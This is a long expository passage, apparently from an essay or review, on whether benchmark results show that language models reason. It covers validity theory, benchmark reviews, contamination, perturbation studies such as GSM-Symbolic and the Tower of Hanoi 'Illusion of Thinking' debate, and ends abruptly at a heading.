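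This answers anyone who says that only humans can reason, but it doesn't fully answer Konigsberg, whose claim is about evidence. If the starting probability of reasoning for a healthy adult is 0.99, passing the weak test raises it only to 0.993, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on what we already knew about people. For a model that starts at 0.2, the same pass raises the probability to 0.27. This isn't discrimination, because the rule is the same for both, and the model could make up the difference by passing two independent tests as good as the redesigned one, which would raise its probability to about 0.99. Parity is reasonable if it means using one standard of evidence, but it doesn't follow that a person and a model with the same score deserve the same verdict.

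We also stop extending the polite convention to people when we have a specific reason for doubt. An examiner who suspects that a candidate has seen the exam questions in advance sets new ones, even though the candidate's brain is normal.

Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks an ability. They point out that children talk nonsense and ignore questions but plainly have minds. This is a sensible warning against hasty conclusions, but it can't be right as a general rule, because if passing a test is evidence for an ability, failing it must be evidence against it. With the invented numbers for the redesigned test, a failure would lower the probability of reasoning from 0.2 to about 0.03.

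Cappelen and Dever discuss particular failures more carefully. In one experiment, GPT-4 answered 79% of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of the reversed questions, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Cappelen and Dever reply that people probably do worse on the reversed question too, because they are interested in Tom Cruise and not in his mother, but admit that the drop may be smaller for people. Floridi and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt explicitly asked for a critique. Cappelen and Dever make a similar observation about a puzzle and compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too quickly. Hasty reading could explain the result, but asking for a critique also hints that there is something to criticise. These models are old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

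### Only what models can do

Some people think it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the company wants models that solve important problems and speed up science. He said it was "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to explain their successes away. The blog Leiter Reports (2026) complains that professional philosophers keep making a similar argument when they ask whether anyone would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, so long as it worked.

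Melanie Mitchell, writing in Quanta Magazine, offers AlphaFold as a comparison. This Google DeepMind program predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Mitchell says it relies on extremely complicated statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work. In 2020, the organisers of the CASP competition compared AlphaFold's predictions with protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and most of the predictions were remarkably accurate. Biologists can use AlphaFold without believing that it reasons about chemistry.

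This pragmatic version drops the inference from performance to process. It still needs the inference from the items tested to more items of the same kind, unless someone checks every answer, and the inference to different tasks whenever people use a model for something outside the tests. The position is consistent, but someone who says that only results matter can't then cite those results as proof that a model reasons as people do. Bubeck seems to want to make both claims. When Quanta Magazine asked about OpenAI's proof of an open problem in mathematics, he said that the model was "reasoning like a human would".

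In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that it understood. He told them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. A consistent pragmatist should be willing to replace "reasoning" with a meaningless label like "G0034" when describing what a model does before it answers.

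Leiter Reports objects that philosophers who care only about answers have misunderstood their own subject, in which credible disagreement has lasted for millennia and will never produce a "pile of truths". That may be a good reason for philosophers to care how a model reaches its conclusions, but it doesn't affect the cancer example, because a clinical trial can show that a drug works whether its discoverer reasoned, guessed or copied the formula.

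The example is favourable, though, because the trial provides a check. Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reason so that people can trust them where checking is harder. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says people want a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning. An average score doesn't show that a system does this. Two programs might each get 95% of additions right, one making rare mistakes at random and the other failing whenever a sum needs three carries in a row. The second is better for someone who knows about the fault and never needs such sums, but useless to someone whose work consists of them. To choose between the programs, a user has to know how the sums in the test compare with those in the job.

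## The view that scores can count once the test has been validated

Some philosophers and AI researchers want to treat benchmarks as psychologists treat their tests. They think a score can support the claim that a model reasons, but only after someone has gathered evidence connecting the score to that ability. Psychologists, who have long had to work out what test scores show about people outside the test, call this validation. It requires more than a wide range of good results, but not a full theory of how the model works.

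### Three accounts of validity

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or reasoning, that nobody can observe directly but that psychologists assume affects test results. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used an invented example to explain how to validate a test of a construct. Scores on a test called X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measurements rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such pattern.) This result is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating, but one who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

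More correlations can help. In the example, scores on X also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, so ambition is an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl thought we could be fairly confident that X measures anxiety if the theory of anxiety can explain the correlations that appeared and predicts none that didn't. They called such a web of predictions a nomological network. ("Nomological" comes from Greek and means "lawful", according to Trochim's *The Nomological Network*.) On this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

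Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. Kane's method is to list every assumption behind a particular use of a score, then look for evidence for and against each one. These assumptions connect the answers to a score, the score to results on similar questions, those results to performance outside the test, and that performance to a decision, such as whom to hire. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Messick also wanted to consider the ethical consequences of using a test.

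In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defended a simpler, realist account, in which a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. The date also correlates with temperature, but a calendar doesn't measure temperature because changes in temperature don't cause the date to change.

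| Account | A reasoning benchmark is valid if | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network (Cronbach and Meehl) | its scores relate to other scores as a theory of reasoning predicts | correlations between tests |
| Stated assumptions (Messick, Kane) | every assumption behind the conclusion has support | whatever each assumption needs |
| Realist (Borsboom and colleagues) | differences in reasoning cause differences in scores | experiments on the process |

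### The case for networks

In March 2026 the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argued in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that nomological networks suit language models best. He objects to the realist account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as though it did. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow operations such as addition, but he thinks they haven't found any for something as broad as reasoning. A strict realist could conclude that benchmarks don't measure models' capabilities at all. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people use capability terms to describe and predict what models do.

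He complains that Messick and Kane tell researchers to check conclusions about reasoning without helping them work out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Networks are also easier to build for models than for people, because a researcher can run fifty benchmarks on the same model, while few people would sit through fifty long tests.

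Freiesleben takes his example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. Researchers would first build and check a benchmark for each task, then define a model's reasoning score as a weighted average of its results on the reasoning tasks. Across many models, this score should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. If the scores don't follow this pattern, the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Researchers can't tell which from the data alone, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

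This is a good plan for testing claims about reasoning as performance, but it can't establish reasoning as process. That would require showing that the intermediate steps cause the answer, which no pattern of correlations between scores can do. Freiesleben accepts that a network's fit to the data only partly justifies describing models in psychological terms. Claiming that models reason in the process sense requires the kind of evidence that realists demand, however hard it is to get.

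The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin defined capability differently in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They hold, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This helps explain why low scores can mislead. A base model might continue a logic problem with a wrong answer because textbooks sometimes give one deliberately. It wasn't trying to solve the problem, so its failure tells us little about its capability. But "trying" needs a definition that doesn't assume the model has intentions. "Reliably" also needs a stated range of conditions, and a benchmark covers only some of them. The account defines capability by success, so a model could be capable of solving logic problems without using a process that counts as reasoning.

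### From 92% to "this model reasons mathematically"

Suppose a model correctly answers 920 of 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set, and someone draws the familiar conclusion that it reasons mathematically. Here, reasoning mathematically means reliably solving many kinds of mathematical problems through steps that support and cause the answers. Kane's method shows that this conclusion depends on at least nine assumptions.

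| | Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer key is right, and the scoring program reads the model's answers correctly. | People mark a sample of the answers again. |
| 2 | The score belongs to the model and not to tools or repeated attempts. | Testers describe the whole set-up and rerun the test without the extras. |
| 3 | The score isn't a matter of luck. | The margin of error is small (here about 1.7 points). |
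| 4 | The problems are a fair sample of grade-school mathematics. | Designers list the topics and draw problems from each. |
| 5 | The model's training data didn't contain the problems. | The model does equally well on new problems of the same kind. |
| 6 | Mathematical ability decides the result, rather than reading or answer format. | Testers measure those other skills separately. |
| 7 | No shortcut could produce the score. | The model still succeeds on altered problems where shortcuts fail. |
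| 8 | Success carries over to other mathematics. | The model does well in algebra, geometry and proofs. |
| 9 | The model's steps support and cause its answers. | Experimenters change the steps, or the model's internals, and see whether the answer changes. |

A claim that the model would solve about 92% of new problems like these needs only assumptions 1 to 5. A claim about other kinds of mathematics also needs 6 to 8. Assumption 9 is about process, so it needs evidence other than the score. If, for example, each assumption independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 59% chance that the first five were all true, but only a 39% chance that all nine were. People can therefore accept the first claim and still reasonably doubt one that needs all nine assumptions.

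Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, assess GSM8K in a similar way. They note that its designers attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they recommend finding out how much each contributes. Arithmetic mistakes are another complication. Cobbe and colleagues gave their model a calculator, but other testers might not. Bean and colleagues would let models answer with an expression, such as 4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16 for the cookie problem, and have the scoring program calculate the result.

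They also cite evidence that models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they want more clarity from people who stretch the result to "logical reasoning".

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also examined how often benchmark designers provide this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out the less relevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. About 18.5% of the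 benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning.

| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A contested definition (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| All items came from whatever data was easily available | 12.3% |
| No estimate of uncertainty and no statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence of construct validity | 46.6% |
| No comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 64.8% |
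| No comparison with people | 67.6% |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The lack of statistics is the easiest to fix and can matter a lot. If two models score 80% and 84% on a test of 100 items, each score has a margin of error of more than seven points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Choosing convenient items can weaken a benchmark in subtler ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which students sit without calculators. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers.

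These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a test can be valid even if its designers didn't show that it was. The experts' judgements also varied. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as well as everything after 2024. It still shows that readers can't assume anyone has checked what a "reasoning" benchmark measures.

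### What correlations between benchmarks can show

Suppose scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.85 across many models. We would expect this if both measured mathematical ability, and psychologists call such agreement convergent validity. But if both benchmarks also correlate at 0.84 with a history quiz, all three could be measuring how good a model is in general. If the correlation with the quiz is only 0.40, the mathematics benchmarks share something that the quiz lacks. Psychologists call this weaker correlation with a test of a different ability discriminant validity.

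Researchers with many benchmarks look for these patterns with a latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one model's benchmark scores, $f$ lists its levels on a few hidden factors, $L$ gives the strength of each factor's effect on each benchmark, and $e$ contains errors specific to each benchmark. Suppose a single factor affects algebra scores with a strength of 0.8 and geometry scores with a strength of 0.7. If all the quantities are on a standard scale, the two scores should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Researchers estimate the strengths from the correlations they observe.

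The largest such study covered here is Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), which appeared online in February 2026. It used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied tasks that includes logic puzzles and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between task scores was 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list, and only 0.11 for a sports quiz and a puzzle about who is lying.

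In a standard factor model of these scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor in 2024 and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that the factor mostly reflected model size, since models with more parameters tend to do better at almost everything. His structured capabilities model, unlike the standard one, lets the number of parameters influence the hidden factors and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

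The dominant factor disappeared in his version, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that including size showed the general factor to be an illusion. But he also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, and its three largest factors accounted for almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). So the curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved the measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the plain measures of fit slightly worse.

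Kearns then hid each task in turn and predicted how the best-scoring fifth of the models did on it. His average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between his method and the rival was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Still, both methods used models' results on other tasks, and their errors were much smaller on average than those of the prediction from size alone. This is some evidence that models' results on some tasks can help predict their results on another, at least among multiple-choice tasks from one collection.

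The study is weaker evidence for any particular list of abilities. Kearns worked out what his factors might represent only after seeing which tasks went together. Ilić and Gignac started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben also recommends, but Kearns reports that they couldn't find an acceptable fit when they divided the tasks according to it. Theories of human abilities may be a poor guide to how models' abilities are organised.

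A more basic limit is that two scores can correlate without measuring a shared ability. Towns with more dentists also have more bakeries, because both numbers grow with population. Similarly, scores in mathematics and logic may rise together because larger models with more training data do better at both, or because the same developers trained on leaked questions from both tests. Once every model scores near 100%, there is also hardly any variation left to correlate.

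Even a real factor describes how models differ from one another, not what happens inside any one of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a factor can explain why people differ without corresponding to a cause within each person. So correlations can be evidence against a claim that a test measures reasoning, and can support predictions about other tasks, but they can't show that a model reached its answers by reasoning.

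### Rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), argues that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring them. He gives the main evidence in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For years, researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare programs that recognise images. Programs that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other collections too, although their accuracy varied a lot between collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection full of noisy data from the web. When they trained the main programs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

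Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less reliable than rankings of those image programs, which trained on the same data. Each language model has its own training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. A worse model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and a leaderboard orders models by average rank.

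| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with only B to beat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, with only A to beat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after weak models C and D join | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after weak models C and D join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

C and D come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third. B is now ahead of A, although neither has changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but a task on which scores vary widely would then have more influence. Hardt says the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to irrelevant changes like this one.

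According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His evidence supports choosing between models by their rank, at least when their preparation was similar. It gives much weaker support to a claim about reasoning, because a ranking only compares models with one another. One could rank pocket calculators by how many sums they get right, but the ranking would not show that the best one reasons.

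### Which system earned the score

A score can also reflect tools and computation added to the model. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares two results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which the paper describes as the same model with tools and several lines of computation running in parallel, scored 57.2%. Leaderboards listed both as "GPT-5.5", although the 15.8-point difference came from these additions. A pilot audit of 26 entries on 11 benchmarks found that such undisclosed additions were widespread, and the paper proposes that developers account for the computation used when they report scores.

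Additions like these can have a very large effect. A model that solves each problem in a test 40% of the time would reach about 92% if a program ran it five times on each problem and always recognised a correct answer. Treating the 92% as the model's own reliability would greatly overstate how often it succeeds with one attempt and no checker.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, is a more recent case. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the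 text the model has to keep track of.

The lower score may not be the true one. If the features only stop the model from losing track of earlier moves, they remove an obstacle, as glasses do for someone taking a written exam. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the higher score would then be better evidence of the model's capability. If the features do part of the problem-solving, the credit for the higher score belongs to the combined system. Testers could check this by giving weaker models the same features. If those models also scored close to 100%, the features would probably be doing much of the problem-solving.

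### Validation without a finished theory

The most serious objection to this view is that validation needs a theory of reasoning, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Without it, they can't say which correlations to expect or which problems make up a fair sample. Even psychologists have trouble with this. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Borsboom doubts that psychological networks are ever detailed enough to pick out a single construct.

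Freiesleben replies that richer networks are possible for models because they are easy to test on many tasks. That helps, but the number of models can be misleading, because slightly different copies of one model are closer to a single test subject than to many separate ones. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard that Kearns used, and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones.

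Cronbach and Meehl gave a better reply when they argued that a measurement and a theory can improve together. People first judged heat by touch. The mercury thermometer matched these judgments well enough to be worth using, then proved more consistent. Different observers got the same reading, for example, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature. The thermometer had replaced touch as the standard before physicists explained heat by the motion of tiny particles, even though its makers had started with a vague idea of what they were measuring.

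The comparison shows that researchers can start validating benchmarks before they agree on what reasoning is. People came to trust the thermometer because it revealed regularities, such as stable melting points, that touch was too crude to detect. To validate a reasoning benchmark, researchers would need to find similar regularities in its results. An obvious candidate is that a model that can solve a problem should still solve it after someone changes the names, numbers or wording without making it harder.

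## Whether success survives changes to the test questions

Researchers have changed benchmark questions and checked whether models still get them right. Some write new questions to match an old set, some alter the names, numbers or wording of existing questions, and some make a puzzle bigger but keep its rules. Models often score lower on the changed questions. This could be because they relied on memory or a shortcut, but a model that reasons would probably also score lower if the changed questions were harder.

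### Questions the models may have seen

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that no model could have seen at the time. They had people write the problems and matched them to GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share that people could solve. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems also tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised part of the test.

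A model whose score falls from 80% to 72% on new problems still solves most of them. Contamination inflated some GSM8K scores, but it doesn't account for most of the correct answers. GSM8K scores are therefore a fairly good guide to how well models solve new problems of the same kind, though they are too high for some models.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sign of contamination in the AIME. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although human test-takers did better in 2025. If the 2025 problems were no harder, the models may have done better on the 2024 ones because solutions were already online. The exams are short, so this is only weak evidence, but the human results make it more informative than a drop in the models' scores alone.

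Contamination also affects tests of programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model passes if its changes to the code pass a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. On such a problem, a model that remembers the original programmer's solution may pass while a model that works out a different correct solution fails. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

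### Changed names, numbers and details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by a group at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh, turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In the problem about Beth's cookies, for example, a new version might replace Beth with Omar and four batches with seven. The group tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. Most scored lower on average than they did on the original 100. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to about 79%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Some models' scores also differed by more than 12 points from one set to another.

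Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that much of the variation could be chance. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each problem right, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Chance alone could therefore produce a spread of 12 points. They also pointed out that the templates could produce larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder. A fall in many models' scores at once is less likely to be chance, but harder arithmetic could still explain it.

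Another version of the test adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o scored about 32 points lower on these problems than on GSM8K. The largest drop was about 65 points, and the smallest was 17.5 points, for the early reasoning model o1-preview.

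These drops are far too large to be chance, and 185 is the answer one would expect from a system that assumes it must use every number in a problem. But people also learn to assume this at school. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 French primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. 76 of them used the numbers to work out an age. They could add, but they too relied on a shortcut, a habit that works for ordinary school problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had no human results for their problems and tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how adults or current models would do.

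### None of the other answers

Changing the numbers works only for mathematics. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposed a change that works for any multiple-choice question. It replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. In a question about the capital of Australia, this option would replace Canberra and appear alongside Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A model that has only learned to link the question with "Canberra" can no longer pick it, but one that knows the capital can still rule out the other three cities.

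All the models lost accuracy when the questions changed. The average loss was 57% on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. Individual models lost between 10% and 93%. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate model on the original questions, but a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost the least accuracy.

Much of this loss probably occurs because the changed questions are harder, rather than because the models had memorised the originals. To choose "none of the other answers", a model must reject every alternative instead of just recognising one good answer. Research on exams has found that this option tends to make questions harder for people as well. The private questions help to separate the two explanations, because the models are much less likely to have seen them. If the change made both sets harder to the same degree, only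 the extra 7 points on MMLU would be a sign of contamination. This estimate is rough because the two sets also differ in other ways, but the effect is much smaller than one might infer from the 57% figure.

### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts more directly in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as one shape being inside another. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid, then checked whether the rule expressed the intended idea.

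When the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, the best ones were about as accurate as people, but their rules were more often based on surface features. In an invented example, the intended rule might be to keep the largest shape, but a model might keep the shape with the highest colour number because that happens to fit the examples. Both rules could produce the correct grid.

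When the models received the same puzzles as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply. But many of their rules still expressed the intended idea, and the models often failed only when applying them. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the ideas on text puzzles and understated it on picture puzzles. Quanta Magazine mentions only the shortcuts, which it likens to "gaming the system".

One weakness of the method is that a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer. The model's answer on a new grid where the two rules give different results would be better evidence. In the invented example, the testers would give the largest shape a low colour number.

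### Four puzzles of increasing size

The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules, so they chose four puzzles.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, one first moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then moves the $n-1$ discs on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves,

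$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disc roughly doubles the work. Three discs take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers must swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

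Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training. They tested each model 25 times on every puzzle size. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 discs, but the models began to fail at 7 or 8. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 discs, and its accuracy collapsed at 9.

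Three other results made the failures look like more than a lack of stamina:

- The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi of 31 moves, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, usually by about the fourth. The researchers suggested that River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs may be rare on the web.
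- Giving the models an algorithm for solving the puzzle hardly helped. They failed at about the same size, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checker Jumping.

The last result is surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm gives the moves directly. It is less surprising for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in that prompt tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have to search through many dead ends.

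*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the study as proof that even the latest reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond the kind of data they were trained on. Other readers thought the puzzles measured something other than reasoning.

### Long answers and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models were reaching their token limit. He credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. But Lawsen concedes that most of the models collapsed before 9 discs. He suggests that they stopped early to avoid long answers, and cites one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

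Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs and showed where the mistakes occurred. With 8 discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with 10 discs around move 100 out of 1,023. Stopping early to save space would leave a model's list of moves unfinished, but it would not cause an illegal move. The output limit therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse.

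Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. This shows that the models could state the general method. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have remembered the program.

His objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had originally counted those cases as failures. They dropped those cases but noted that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

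*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

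A puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips without ever separating an actor from their agent. Five pairs with a boat for three need a more careful plan. These results show that the collapse in River Crossing wasn't caused by a general limit on the number of moves a model can make.

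The result was different for the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one ended, so no single answer had to be long. Gemini still began to fail at about 8 discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They struggled with as few as 4 discs, often moving them back and forth without progress.

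### How small mistakes add up

Another explanation is that the models had the right method but occasionally made a mistake in applying it. In a comment on the Apple study, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out that if each move is right with probability $p$, the chance of getting all $m$ moves right is $p^m$. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of success if 1 move in 100 is wrong | Chance of success if 1 move in 1,000 is wrong |
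|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A model that makes mistakes on a steady 1% of moves would do well with 3 discs and almost never succeed with 10. Its first mistake would come, on average, around move 100, roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found it for 10 discs. A sharp collapse is therefore not evidence that the model stopped reasoning. *LEAD* (2026), which also tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, cites other recent work that traces failures on long problems to mistakes in carrying out the steps more often than to an inability to plan.

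A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. The early moves are no harder with 12 discs, so a system that follows the algorithm should do equally well on them. Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 choose the most probable token every time, and it still failed, so random choices between tokens can't be the main cause, though systematic mistakes could be.

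A model that makes one mistake every 100 moves might still show reasoning as process, but nobody could rely on it to solve a problem that takes 255 moves.

### Letting the models use tools

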